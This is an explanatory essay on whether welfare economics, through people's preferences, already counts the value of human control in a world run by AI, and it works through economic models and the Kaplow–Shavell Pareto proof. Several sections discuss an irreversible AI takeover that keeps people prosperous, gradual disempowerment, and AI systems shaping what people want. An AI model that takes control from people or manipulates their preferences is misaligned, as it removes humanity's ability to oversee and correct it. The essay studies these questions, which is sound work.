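# Do preferences already capture the value of human agency? The welfarist reply and its critics

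## What the dispute is about: welfare, preferences and human control

Welfare economics is the study of how to judge whether one state of society is better than another. Advanced AI raises a hard case for it, a world in which everyone is rich, safe and long-lived, and AI systems competently run the firms, ministries, courts and armies. People still choose what to eat, whom to marry and how to spend their days. But human decisions no longer change the course of any economy or state, and people could not take that power back if they wanted to.

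This world scores about as high as possible on the measure that economists of AI mostly use. Critics think the measure leaves something out and want to add an agency term, which would give human control weight beyond what people's own preferences give it. Welfarist economists reply that if people care about control, their preferences already cover it. Part of this dispute is a real disagreement about ethics, but a good deal of it comes from people using "welfare" to mean different things.

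### Why the disputed case scores so well

The standard set-up is easiest to see in the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Running it for $T$ years raises consumption per person from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, where $g$ is the growth rate, and leaves a probability $e^{-\delta T}$ that humanity survives, where $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. Expected welfare is then

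$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho}\,N\,u(c_0e^{gT}),$$

with $N$ people, a discount rate $\rho$, and a function $u$ that turns consumption into utility. Death counts as zero.

The best length of time to run the AI depends heavily on the shape of $u$. Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, a risk figure Jones acknowledges is made up. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster, so that utility has a ceiling, the best policy can be to run it for only four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction.

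Whichever curve one picks, though, a future's score in the formula depends only on how much people consume and whether they are alive to consume it. A richer version of the model also gives credit for longer lives. In the disputed case, survival is close to certain and consumption is enormous. If an elected parliament replaced the AI administrators while consumption and survival stayed the same, the score would not change.

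Jones is not unusual in this. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds up utility from consumption over everyone born before humanity goes extinct. The nearest thing in print to the disputed case comes from Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, who define an AI takeover as the point at which AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. They expect a takeover to be irreversible. If the AI's goals match long-run human flourishing, and it corrects them as it learns, the outcome is what they call "cornucopia", and the AI maximises

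$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(C(t))\,dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is human consumption at time $t$. A benevolent human planner facing no risk of extinction would maximise exactly the same thing. So the takeover itself costs nothing. It actually pays, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back: Growiec and Prettner put growth without a takeover at 1.75% a year, whereas an economy run by AI could approach the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. As long as the AI is well aligned, keeping humans in charge appears in the sum only as forgone consumption.

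Growiec and Prettner see some value in human control. They count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as "doom", alongside extinction, and they list loss of agency and purpose among the slow side effects that might build up in an automated world. But their welfare function doesn't count that loss directly. The loss lowers welfare only by making human survival less likely, so an aligned AI that kept people alive and prosperous would still get the highest score.

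Ruan (2026) takes the critics' side in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, arguing that a social objective made up only of consumption, aggregate utility or survival leaves much of a good life unspecified. Ruan would count agency as one of several dimensions of flourishing, with critical thresholds below which gains in other dimensions cannot make up for a loss. The proposal deliberately uses few equations, so it is hard to tell at what rate Ruan would trade consumption for control above those thresholds.

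### Consumption, preferences and welfarism

Is that complaint aimed at welfare economics, or only at a crude version of it? The answer depends on keeping three ideas apart.

The models above treat welfare as consumption, which economists know is a simplification. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) describes how macroeconomists typically assume one representative person whose utility depends on the quantity of a single fictitious good. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but welfare economics doesn't require it.

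Welfare as preference satisfaction is much broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. The things ranked can be whole states of the world, and so can include anything the person cares about. Manski mentions concern for how other people fare, for the rightness of actions whatever their results, and even for the method by which society combines its members' preferences. Someone can prefer an elected parliament to an equally competent machine. But few philosophers claim that satisfying any preference a person happens to have makes that person better off, and those who favor the approach usually refine it.

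Welfarism is a rule for ranking societies only by the welfare of the individuals in them. It does not specify what that welfare consists of. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020), in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, trace the word to the economist John Hicks, who used it in 1959 for a concern with the part of welfare that money can measure. Amartya Sen coined it again, independently, in 1977, for any approach that ignores all information about a social state except the personal welfare of the people in it. Sen, a critic of welfarism, thought this restriction severe. Some economists also define individual welfare as nothing more than each person's own ranking of outcomes, but the dispute over AI concerns the broader rule.

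Some notation makes the difference plain. Let $x$ be a complete description of a society, and $U_i(x)$ the welfare of person $i$ in it. A welfarist ranks societies by

$$W(x) = F\big(U_1(x),\dots,U_n(x)\big)$$

and by nothing else. The consumption models are a special case, in which $U_i(x)$ is just $u(c_i)$. A critic who wants an agency term proposes, in the simplest version,

$$W(x) = F\big(U_1(x),\dots,U_n(x)\big) + \alpha A(x),$$

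where $A(x)$ measures how much control humans have and $\alpha$ is the weight it gets. The welfarist says $\alpha$ should be zero, and is free to say so while agreeing that $u(c_i)$ is a hopeless account of anyone's welfare. A good argument against the consumption models is therefore not yet an argument against welfarism. It might only show that somebody should write down a better $U_i$, one in which control appears.

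Backhouse and colleagues give an example in which people care only about their own incomes, and the political regime has no effect on anyone's income. A welfarist would then have no grounds for asking whether people lived in a democracy or under a dictatorship. This sounds damning largely because the example is unrealistic. Actual people care what sort of regime they live under, so the regime affects their welfare in the preference sense, and the welfarist has to count it.

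### What someone would pay to keep control

Economists often measure how much people care about something by asking what they would give up for it. Suppose an office worker has a thermostat in her room, and the building's owner offers to run it from a central computer at exactly the temperature she would have picked. She might pay at most £5 a month to keep the dial. This is her willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain or keep something. If the dial were hers by right, she might refuse to surrender it for less than £12 a month. This is her willingness to accept, the least a person would take as compensation for losing something. Because the room is equally warm either way, both sums measure what the dial is worth to her apart from the warmth.

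The two sums can differ, partly because her income limits what she can pay but not what she can demand. Cost-benefit analysis commonly adds up willingness to pay across a population, which, as Manski points out, gives more weight to people with more money. A poor person who cares intensely about having a say in how society runs may add very little to the total.

Control also differs from the feeling of control. If the owner secretly disconnected the dial, the worker might go on turning it contentedly for years, but she would no longer have control, meaning actual power over the temperature. A preference for real control is a preference about how the world is, so a convincing imitation does not satisfy it, even if the person never finds out.

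### Control over what?

The most familiar kind of control is over one's own choices, such as where to set a thermostat. People also have some power over collective decisions, such as who governs, what the law says and where an economy puts its resources. And they have some power over how their values form, through what they read, whom they argue with, how they bring up their children and what they decide to take seriously. People can lose one of these kinds of control and keep another. In the disputed case, they keep most of their own choices but lose all control over collective decisions. How their values develop depends on who supplies their news, teaching and companionship.

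*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that something like the disputed case could come about without a robot coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting, buying, striking and boycotting. The systems also implicitly depend on people, which may matter more. In the United States, around 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Consumers can get coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because they do useful work.

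AI that works better and more cheaply than people would remove the dependence. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose to firms that did not, so even managers who disliked the trend would go along with it. States would get their revenue from AI profits instead of citizens' wages, and would no longer need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. A government that replaces lost wages with payments to everyone gains economic leverage over its citizens when they are already losing their leverage over it.

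On this argument, people mainly lose control over collective decisions, as described above, but they also lose some control over how their values form, through changes in culture. Ideas have always depended on people to hold them, so ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems that write, select and spread culture would weaken this check. They could also learn what hooks people much faster than people could learn to resist it. People keep control over their own choices longest. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and purchasing power while their share of influence shrinks. They struggle to meet basic needs only in absolute disempowerment.

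The argument is a chain of plausible incentives supported by historical analogies, with no formal model or test. Its central claim, that institutions serve people largely because they need people, is hard to check because, as Kulveit and colleagues say, nobody has ever seen a society where that need was absent. Oil states offer suggestive evidence, but they still depend on people for policing.

Relative disempowerment matters more to the dispute about welfare than absolute disempowerment does. No one needs a separate term for agency to object to a world in which people cannot afford food. But Kulveit and colleagues call relative economic disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never falls below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. A consumption model cannot register that loss, but a preference-based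 measure can if people mind it.

### The welfarist reply

The welfarist reply, in its general form, is that if people value control over their lives and their societies, their preferences already include that value. It shows in what they would pay to keep control or accept as compensation for losing it. A separate term for agency therefore either adds nothing or counts the same value twice.

The welfarist reply does not depend on anything special about AI. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have given the best-known general defence of welfarism. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, accepts the reply if autonomy is only an object of preference and if preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. Under those conditions, a person's autonomy can go into the welfare function as one more thing the person values. But Perrier adds that autonomy is also a condition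 under which people form their preferences.

The main objections all challenge that point. People who lose power may stop wanting it, which philosophers call adaptive preference. AI systems may change what people want, whether or not anyone intends this. People not yet born may grow up with preferences that other people or machines have fixed in advance.

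## The argument that everything people value is already counted

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed their defence of welfarism for legal rules, not AI. They argued against principles of fairness, such as the principle that a punishment should fit the crime. But they use "fairness" for any principle that gives weight to something other than individuals' well-being. An agency term usually does that, so whatever they establish about fairness in this sense also applies to human control.

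### What goes into well-being

In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell (2003) define well-being very broadly, to include goods and services, aesthetic fulfilment, feelings for other people and anything else a person values. This includes a taste for fairness. Someone may feel better for knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve, much as someone else enjoys fine wine. Kaplow and Shavell argue that an economist should find out empirically how much weight the person gives that taste and count it at that weight, regardless of what the economist thinks people ought to value.

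Welfarists can count a preference for freedom in the same way. If each citizen would give up a tenth of their income to keep an elected parliament, a welfarist counts replacing it with a machine as a loss of that size to each of them, which could easily be enough to condemn the change. The welfarist counts no loss if citizens would give up nothing to keep the parliament.

Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, also class a principle as one of fairness if it weighs something people care about differently from how they weigh it themselves. The charge of double counting starts from this definition. Suppose control is worth 3 units of utility to each of two people, and a planner who adds up utilities also adds a bonus of 2 whenever humans are in control. The planner then values control at 8, while the two people together value it at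 6.

That is a mistake if the bonus is supposed to measure what control is worth to those two people, since the 6 already measures it. A critic can answer that the bonus stands for a value that control has whether or not it makes anyone better off, so nothing is counted twice. But the critic then has to defend a value that is separate from everyone's well-being, and Kaplow and Shavell have a second argument against any value of that kind.

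### The Pareto proof

The Pareto principle holds that if everyone strictly prefers one state of society to another, that state is better. Few people want to reject it. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) prove that any measure of social welfare that gives weight to something besides individuals' utilities must sometimes violate the principle. The proof requires one technical condition, continuity, which means that a tiny change in the amount of some good that everyone wants must not make the measure jump.

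With $x$, $y$ and $U_i$ used as before, let $Z$ be the score that the measure gives. The proof has four steps.

1. If $Z$ depends on something besides utilities, there must be two states in which every person is equally well off, $U_i(x)=U_i(y)$, but which get different scores. Call the higher-scoring one $x$, so that $Z(x)>Z(y)$. If no such pair existed, the utilities alone would fix the score and the measure would be welfarist after all.
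2. Give everyone in $y$ a little more of the good they all want, and call the result $y^+$. Now $U_i(y^+)>U_i(y)$ for every person.
3. By continuity, a small enough gift raises the score by less than the gap between $x$ and $y$. So $Z(x)>Z(y^+)$.
4. But $U_i(y^+)>U_i(y)=U_i(x)$ for every person. Everyone strictly prefers $y^+$ to $x$, and the measure still ranks $x$ higher.

In the verbal version of the argument in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2000), the gift is a saving in administrative costs of perhaps a penny per person. Anyone who thinks a serious injustice matters more than a penny per person has to prefer the just society, even though everyone in it would be a penny better off in the unjust one.

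Suppose social welfare includes an agency term, so that it equals total utility plus 2 if humans hold control. Humans hold control in world A but not in world B. Two people each have a utility of 10 in both worlds, and those figures already include any taste they have for control. Social welfare is then 22 in A and 20 in B. If each person's utility in B rises by 0.5, both strictly prefer B to A, but social welfare in B is only 21, so B still ranks below A.

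Making the bonus smaller doesn't get rid of the problem. A bonus of 2 rules out any equal gain of less than 1 each, and a bonus of 0.02 rules out any equal gain of less than 0.01 each. The range of rejected gains shrinks with the bonus and disappears only when the bonus is zero.

The result rules out much of what critics of consumption-based economics would like to use instead. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in a reply published under the same title as the proof, include capabilities among the standards it excludes. Capabilities are what a person is really able to do and be, so a measure that scores societies by capabilities instead of utilities closely resembles one with an agency term. By Kaplow and Shavell's argument, anyone who accepts the Pareto principle has to reject both measures.

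Kaplow and Shavell admit that real policies almost never make everyone better off. They treat the conflict as a test of principle, arguing that if a principle gives the wrong answer in a clear case, we can't keep using it just because the case at hand is less clear. They also have a simpler argument that doesn't need the continuity condition. If everyone is in the same position, for example if every driver is equally likely to injure someone or to get hurt, then whatever is worse for one is worse for all. Whenever fairness and welfare recommend different rules in such a case, the fair rule makes everyone worse off. The Golden Rule, Kant's categorical imperative and the "veil of ignorance", under which people choose rules without knowing who they will be, all involve judging principles as if we were in this position.

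Loss of control to AI is closer to the symmetrical case than most legal disputes are, since no human is in charge afterwards. It still isn't symmetrical, because a prime minister loses far more power than a voter with one vote among tens of millions, and people living under a dictatorship may have had none to lose.

The case is strongest on autonomy, because people who want an agency term usually appeal to freedom and self-government. In the example, both people would choose the improved B, but a planner who counts the agency bonus would overrule them. Kaplow and Shavell think defenders of autonomy should find this especially awkward, because the people whose autonomy is at stake would unanimously reject the principle. Arguably, the planner would be taking control away from them on the ground that control is good.

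It is a good argument against a planner who imposes the bonus from outside, but the step from what people prefer to what they would agree to is rather quick. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman objected to the same step in an earlier defence of economic efficiency by the judge Richard Posner. In *The Grounds of Welfare* (2003), Coleman points out that people sometimes think it wrong to do what they would prefer, and so refuse. If "prefers" means "would choose", consent follows from preference by definition and can't be a separate reason to respect preferences.

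### Rules that give way when everyone agrees

An obvious repair is to count the agency term unless everyone would rather do without it. The legal scholars Howard Chang and Richard Craswell proposed rules of this general kind for fairness. In Chang's version, from *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), people have a right to the fairest option available but can waive it, and society departs from that option if everyone prefers another. In the example, such a rule picks A over the original B but switches to B once both people gain from it. The rule satisfies the Pareto principle and still gives weight to control whenever people disagree.

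Kaplow and Shavell make two objections. The first is that these hybrid rules can rank options in a circle. They illustrate this with three legal regimes, but adding a third world, M, to the two-world example also produces a circle. In M, humans and AI systems share control, which earns half the bonus, and one person does much better than the other.

| World | Who holds control | Utilities | Bonus | Score |
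|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Humans | 10 and 10 | 2 | 22 |
| M | Shared | 12 and 8.5 | 1 | 21.5 |
| Improved B | AI | 10.5 and 10.5 | 0 | 21 |

The two people disagree about A and M, so the rule goes by the score and ranks A above M. They also disagree about M and the improved B, so it again goes by the score and ranks M above the improved B. But both people prefer the improved B to A, so the rule sets the score aside and ranks the improved B above A, which makes the ranking circular. Kaplow and Shavell call a rule like this a "non-theory" because one cannot work out, even in principle, what it favours. They report that when they pressed Craswell on the point in private correspondence, he sent a more exact version that had the same kind of fault.

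Chang responds by denying that the ranking of two options must stay the same whatever else is available. In a case he borrows from Amartya Sen, a prude would prefer that nobody read a racy book, but would rather read it himself than let a more easygoing neighbour enjoy it. The prude normally has a right not to read the book, but if the neighbour really could read it, the prude may waive that right to prevent him from doing so. Whether the prude or nobody should read the book therefore depends on whether the neighbour could read it. Kaplow and Shavell find this absurd. They argue that the availability of an option that will be rejected anyway should not affect which of the others is morally better.

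They support this with a story about Bill, the richest man in a society where everyone else is close to starving. Lifting the others out of misery would cost him one cent and violate some trivial right of his, so a theory that lets him insist on the right leaves them to starve. But if there is a third option that violates nobody's rights and costs him far more, the same theory approves the first rescue. Chang replies that no reasonable theory of fairness would have given Bill that veto. This answers the example of Bill but not the circle, which also appears in the table above, where nobody is starving and nobody has an outrageous veto.

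Chang's position is less odd than it sounds when applied to consent, because what people agree to depends on their alternatives. Agreeing to let AI run the government means something different if keeping human government was a real option. But Chang's approach can't give each future a single score that stays the same whatever the alternatives are, and economists need such a score to compare consumption paths under different AI policies. The approach turns the agency term into a right that people may waive, which is a different proposal from adding $\alpha A(x)$ to a social welfare function.

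The second objection is that under a hybrid rule, a tiny change in one person's welfare can determine whether unfairness counts at all. Suppose everyone suffers some unfairness under a policy, and each person minds it exactly as much as losing \$1,000. If the policy also gives every person \$1,000.00000000001, everyone is better off and the hybrid rule gives the unfairness no weight. If one person gets exactly \$1,000, that person is no better off, and the unfairness counts in full. As Kaplow and Shavell say, it seems very strange that a billionth of a cent could matter so much. Similarly, if all eight billion people preferred an AI-run world, the rule would ignore the bonus for human control, but it would count the whole bonus if one of them became indifferent.

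Craswell answered that any theory of individual rights has jumps like this, and that the law draws sharp lines all the time. Kaplow and Shavell reply that many philosophers who believe in rights are willing to trade them off smoothly against other things, and that setting a minimum driving age doesn't mean believing that people mature suddenly when they reach it. They also raise a puzzle about uncertainty. Suppose a reform would benefit a million people on average, but exactly one of them, nobody knows who, will end up very slightly worse off. Beforehand everyone wants the reform, so the hybrid rule approves it. If the planner then learns who the loser is, the rule has to reject the reform, although the planner knew all along that there would be one loser.

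Consent sometimes makes a sharp difference to what is permitted. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has said yes but not on one who is still undecided, even if the two want the operation almost equally. The first patient's act of agreeing makes the difference. Chang's rule infers a waiver from preferences, without requiring anyone to agree, and if people automatically waive a right for a fraction of a cent, it is hard to believe that the right mattered much. A rule that required actual agreement before humans gave up control would stand up better to this objection, but it would be a rule about procedure and could block changes that everyone wants.

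Chang also mentions a less demanding way to satisfy the Pareto principle, which is to use fairness only to break exact ties in welfare. A planner could then choose A over the original B, because both have a total utility of 20. But any welfare gain in B, however small, would outweigh human control, so few people who want an agency term would accept this approach.

### Is the Pareto principle a reason to accept welfarism?

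Some critics think that the whole argument just unpacks a definition. Kaplow and Shavell define fairness as whatever gives weight to things other than welfare, so pursuing it sometimes reduces welfare, and they admit that this part of their case is a tautology. Coleman replies that one can equally say that pursuing welfare sometimes reduces fairness. The tautology therefore doesn't show which of the two should take priority. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, similarly thinks that the Pareto proof itself gives no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics.

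That seems a little too dismissive. The Pareto principle isn't the same as welfarism, and plenty of people who believe in rights also believe that if everyone prefers one world to another, it's the better world. The proof shows that no smooth, consistent measure can respect both beliefs, which they may well not have known. Kaplow and Shavell say that the result surprised them too. Still, someone who is ready to drop the Pareto principle can accept the example and say that A is better, because the improved B is 1 unit better for the two people taken together but lacks something worth 2. The proof gives such a person no further reason to change their mind, although they still have to explain whom A is better for.

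Kaplow and Shavell also try to explain why people still feel drawn to fairness. We learn or inherit rules such as keeping promises because they generally make life go better, and we continue to feel bound by them even when following them does harm. A similar explanation could apply to control. People without power have tended to fare badly, so we should expect to feel uneasy about a world in which we had none, even if we were told to assume that the machines were kind. Coleman objects that explaining where a belief comes from doesn't show that it is false, and that a similar story would explain our belief in the importance of welfare. His logic is right, but the explanation still gives us some reason to be careful with gut reactions to the disputed case, because it is hard to imagine being both powerless and permanently safe.

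Coleman's positive view is more useful to the critics of the AI models. He holds that people are planning agents who form projects and carry them out, and that a life is something they do, not just something that happens to them. This is why being able to act on one's own preferences matters, "not because people have a taste for autonomy". On this view, a person who had lost that taste would still lose something if they could not act on their own preferences.

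But if autonomy is good for each person, it belongs inside that person's $U_i$, and a ranking based on those $U_i$ is still welfarist. Coleman thinks that justice matters separately from welfare, but his point about planning agents doesn't require that. Kaplow and Shavell say that their thesis doesn't depend on their own view of well-being, and that someone with a different view should judge policies by well-being in that sense. That position is consistent, but their claim that people's preferences already include the value of control is separate, and a welfarist can reject it. Such a welfarist could add an agency term that gives control more weight than people's preferences do, and still rank societies only by how well off individuals are. The measure could then go against unanimous preferences, but not against what is best for everyone.

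Welfarism also needs outside help to combine individual utilities. Except where everyone gains, its verdict depends on the function $F$ that combines them, which might add them up or favour the worst off. The law professor Daniel Farber argues in *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?* (2003) that nobody can choose $F$ on welfarist grounds, because social welfare can't be measured without an $F$. A society also needs a procedure for choosing $F$, and it can't choose that procedure on welfarist grounds either, for the same reason. Kaplow and Shavell accept that welfarism needs a separate judgement about distribution and leave that judgement open. In a world run by AI systems, whoever chooses $F$ is making perhaps the largest collective decision there is. A welfarist can count people's wish to take part in that decision, but must already have an $F$ to combine those wishes.

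### When losing control changes what people want

The most important limit on the proof for AI came up in a debate that wasn't about AI. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept that the result holds for a society with a single preference profile, meaning one fixed list of everyone's preferences. But they object that social choice theorists usually take welfarism to mean something stronger, that a welfarist must use the same function $F$ for every possible profile. The proof doesn't establish this without extra assumptions.

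Kaplow and Shavell agree but reply that this makes no difference to their argument. They were arguing against people who want something besides utility to count within a given society, such as whether its punishments fit its crimes. Those people would still object if each society went purely by its own members' utilities and societies differed only in the method they used. This is a fair answer for legal rules, since changing the law on car accidents, for example, probably has little effect on what people want out of life.

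A permanent loss of control might change what people prefer. Suppose the two people in the example would now give world A a 10 and the improved B an 8, because they value running their own affairs and don't expect the extra comfort to make up for losing that. Suppose also that after twenty years of AI government they would give B a 10.5 and A a 9, because they have lost the habit of politics and find the idea of it tiring. Everyone prefers A if we ask them beforehand and B if we ask them afterwards. To apply the Pareto principle, we need one set of preferences that ranks both worlds, but here we have two sets that disagree.

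If preferences change, the proof fails at its fourth step, $U_i(y^+)>U_i(x)$. That comparison makes sense only if both sides use the same function $U_i$, but the left side now reflects the person's later preferences and the right side the earlier ones. Economists can estimate how strongly one person prefers some things to others, but, as Farber notes, the standard method cannot compare one person's utility level with another's. It also cannot compare a person's utility levels before and after a deep change of preferences.

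Kaplow and Shavell could try to get round this by including people's tastes in the description of the world. In reply to Chang, they do say that the states they compare are complete descriptions, which already include how people feel. One can then write $U_i(x)$ for how well off person $i$ is in $x$, given the tastes that person has there. The proof works again as long as these levels are comparable across different tastes. But a higher $U_i$ now means that one life is better than another for a person who would want different things in each, rather than that $i$ prefers it. Somebody has to decide how to make that comparison, which is awkward for a view whose appeal was that the analyst doesn't decide what matters.

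The single-profile limit also gives the critics an option that Kaplow and Shavell thought nobody wanted. A critic whose only worry about AI is that it will shape what people want might be content to judge each society by its own members' preferences, provided those preferences developed under reasonably free conditions. The same critic might trust the preferences less if machines had produced them. This critic accepts welfarism within a free society but questions whether every preference profile deserves the same treatment, which is where Fleurbaey and colleagues found the proof incomplete.

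Much of the welfarist argument survives. If AI changes living standards without much changing what people want from politics, the proof applies as it stands. It also applies if preferences change but the old and new preferences agree, so that people would choose the AI-run world before the change and endorse it afterwards. Where they disagree, a welfarist can use people's current preferences, which count the loss of control at its full present weight and need no bonus. A welfarist can also build a model that compares outcomes across changing preferences, or correct preferences that rest on mistakes. But none of these approaches can derive the choice of preference profile from the preferences themselves. This leaves a gap in the argument against the agency term, though it doesn't give the critics an argument for including one.

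### Taste, judgement and commitment

So far, control has been described as something people like having. Many who want humanity to stay in charge would instead say that it would be wrong to hand the future over to machines, whether or not they would personally mind living in the result.

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes you better off. If you don't feel any worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for them, and an economist who infers their welfare from that choice will get it wrong.

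The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser similarly complained that Kaplow and Shavell treat judgements as though they were tastes. If Jill likes chocolate and Jack likes vanilla, they have nothing to argue about. But if Jill thinks that eating chocolate is a worthwhile protest against the exploitation of people who harvest vanilla, she could be wrong, and someone could give her reasons to change her mind. The view that humans should govern themselves looks much more like Jill's judgement about the protest than like a taste for chocolate.

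Kaplow and Shavell say first that their thesis does not depend on this. They also deny treating all preferences alike. After a horrible crime, many people may want to see the suspect lynched but deeply regret it once they have calmed down, so an analyst shouldn't treat that demand like a preference for ice cream. But they insist that the weight of a taste for fairness is a matter of fact. Suppose a man feels good because he believes he has done the right thing, though the best moral philosophers would say he was mistaken. If nobody ever tells him, he goes on feeling good, and that is a real part of his well-being. His case differs from that of someone who eats poison by mistake, who suffers whatever they believe.

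In a footnote, they address moral views that don't affect how their holders feel at all. They say that if a person really cares about fairness, some desire must underlie that concern, such as a wish to avoid the guilt of supporting an unfair institution. Without such a desire, the person's view is an opinion about policy or ethics and not part of the person's well-being.

This is a sensible way to keep well-being from including everything, but it leaves the welfarist reply incomplete. Suppose a woman expects to be perfectly content under AI government and would feel no guilt about it, but still believes that humanity ought to run its own affairs. On Kaplow and Shavell's account, her belief isn't part of her well-being, so it isn't already counted. They can fairly say that it shouldn't be, because it is an opinion about how to judge societies and belongs in the argument over what the social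 welfare function should look like. But the critics of the AI models are trying to have that argument, and the answer "your preferences already cover it" doesn't settle it.

A welfarist could instead count a person's whole ranking of societies, including her moral convictions, as her preferences. The claim that everything people value is already counted would then be true, but her utility $U_i$ would no longer measure how well her life goes. A planner who added up these utilities would to some extent be adding up people's ethical opinions, weighted by how strongly they hold them.

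The choice between the two readings can reverse the charge about autonomy. Suppose both people in the example would be better off in the improved B, at 10.5 each, but both believe that humans should govern themselves and would vote for A. A planner who counts only well-being picks B, against the considered judgement of everyone affected, while one who counts their whole rankings picks A without needing an agency term.

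## How a value for control enters the calculation

An economist who relies on people's preferences to capture the value of control has to include control in the utility function, with a weight that matches how much of other things people would give up for it. To see what this involves, suppose for now that preferences stay fixed and that people care only about consumption and control.

The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Let each person's utility be

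$$u(c,a)=\ln c+b\ln a,$$

where $c$ is consumption (1 today), $a$ is control (1 is full control) and $b$ is the weight people give control. For small changes, losing 1% of control is as bad as losing $b$% of consumption.

Now suppose AI raises consumption fivefold while control falls to 0.1. If $b=1$, utility changes by $\ln 5+\ln 0.1=\ln 0.5$, so the change is as bad as halving everyone's consumption. A model containing only $c$ would include the fivefold gain in consumption but not the loss of control.

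People living in that world would pay a great deal to get out of it. The largest share $s$ of their consumption that they would give up to regain full control satisfies

$$\ln\big(5(1-s)\big)=\ln 5+b\ln 0.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-s=0.1^{\,b}.$$

With $b=1$, people would pay 90% of their consumption for full control, which would leave them with half of what people consume today. With $b=0.5$, they would pay 68%, yet they are still as much better off than before AI as if their consumption had risen 58% and they had kept full control. People are worse off than before AI only if $b$ is above about 0.7. So a high willingness to pay for control doesn't by itself show that the change left people worse off.

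Nobody can measure $a$ directly, and the logarithm is also a modeling choice. It makes the loss grow without limit as control approaches zero, so even here no finite amount of consumption could make up for having no control. The example stops at 0.1, so it doesn't depend on this result.

### When no amount of growth is enough

The other choice, how utility depends on consumption, matters more. If $-1/c$ replaces $\ln c$, utility from consumption is $-1$ today and approaches 0 as consumption grows without limit, so growth can never add more than 1. A fivefold rise in consumption adds 0.8. If losing control lowers utility by more than 1, no amount of consumption can compensate.

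A fall in control to 0.1 lowers utility by about $2.3b$, so the cut-off is at $b=0.43$. At today's consumption, the weight $b$ means the same in both versions, because an extra 1% of consumption adds about 0.01 to utility in each. Two people with $b=0.5$ would therefore pay the same today for a little more control. But the person with logarithmic utility would accept the fivefold rise, while the person with bounded utility would turn down a rise of any size.

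Bounded utility is a standard assumption, and economists of AI often prefer it. Jones uses $u(c)=\bar u-1/c$, with $\bar u=7$, for the more cautious of the two cases described earlier. That puts today's utility at 6, matching the estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Infinite consumption would raise utility to 7.

Jones also has a richer model in which consumption would grow at 2% a year without AI, and AI might produce infinite consumption at once. With these preferences, society should accept that offer only if the one-time risk of extinction is below 7.1%. Jones doesn't include control, but adding it takes one line. Suppose the risk of extinction is zero and people permanently lose control worth $D$ a year. With the model's effective discount rate of 2%, the offer is worth taking only if

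$$\frac{7-D}{0.02}\;\geq\;\frac{7}{0.02}-\frac{1}{0.04},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\leq 0.5.$$

The limit is 0.5 rather than 1 because people would have grown richer anyway. In the running example, $D$ exceeds 0.5 once $b$ is above 0.22. This means that anyone willing to give up more than a third of today's consumption to prevent the loss of control should refuse infinite wealth even if it carried no risk.

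If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the same calculation would allow a much higher $D$, up to 2.1. The ceiling limits how much consumption can add to the value of a year of life, but it doesn't limit the value of extra years. Jones makes the same point about extinction risk, where the acceptable level rises from 7.1% to 30.4%. So a welfarist with these preferences might refuse to give up control for unlimited riches alone, but agree if the riches came with a cure for most diseases.

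### What the reply leaves undefended

The weight $b$ comes from the preferences of the people whose welfare is at stake, and the planner adds nothing to it, so the calculation does not need the kind of agency term critics want.

But the same reasoning counts against models that leave out $a$. If preferences already cover control, then control belongs in $u$, and calculating with $u(c)$ alone amounts to assuming that $b$ is zero. Kaplow and Shavell themselves say that the weight people give a taste is something to find out. The reply defends welfarism, but economists can't use it to defend these models unless they find out that weight or show that it wouldn't change their conclusions.

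For some questions it may not matter much. For the questions these models address it plainly could. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell asking how we could keep power over entities more powerful than us forever. The model that follows has a person divide income between consumption and spending $x$ on safety, choosing $x$ to maximise

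$$u(c)+\big(1-\delta(x)\big)\beta V,$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the probability of extinction, $V$ is the value of the rest of one's life and $\beta$ discounts it. US agencies value a life at about \$10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth \$100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In the baseline case the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. All of that money buys survival. Russell's question was about power, and in this model an AI that took power and left everyone alive would do no harm.

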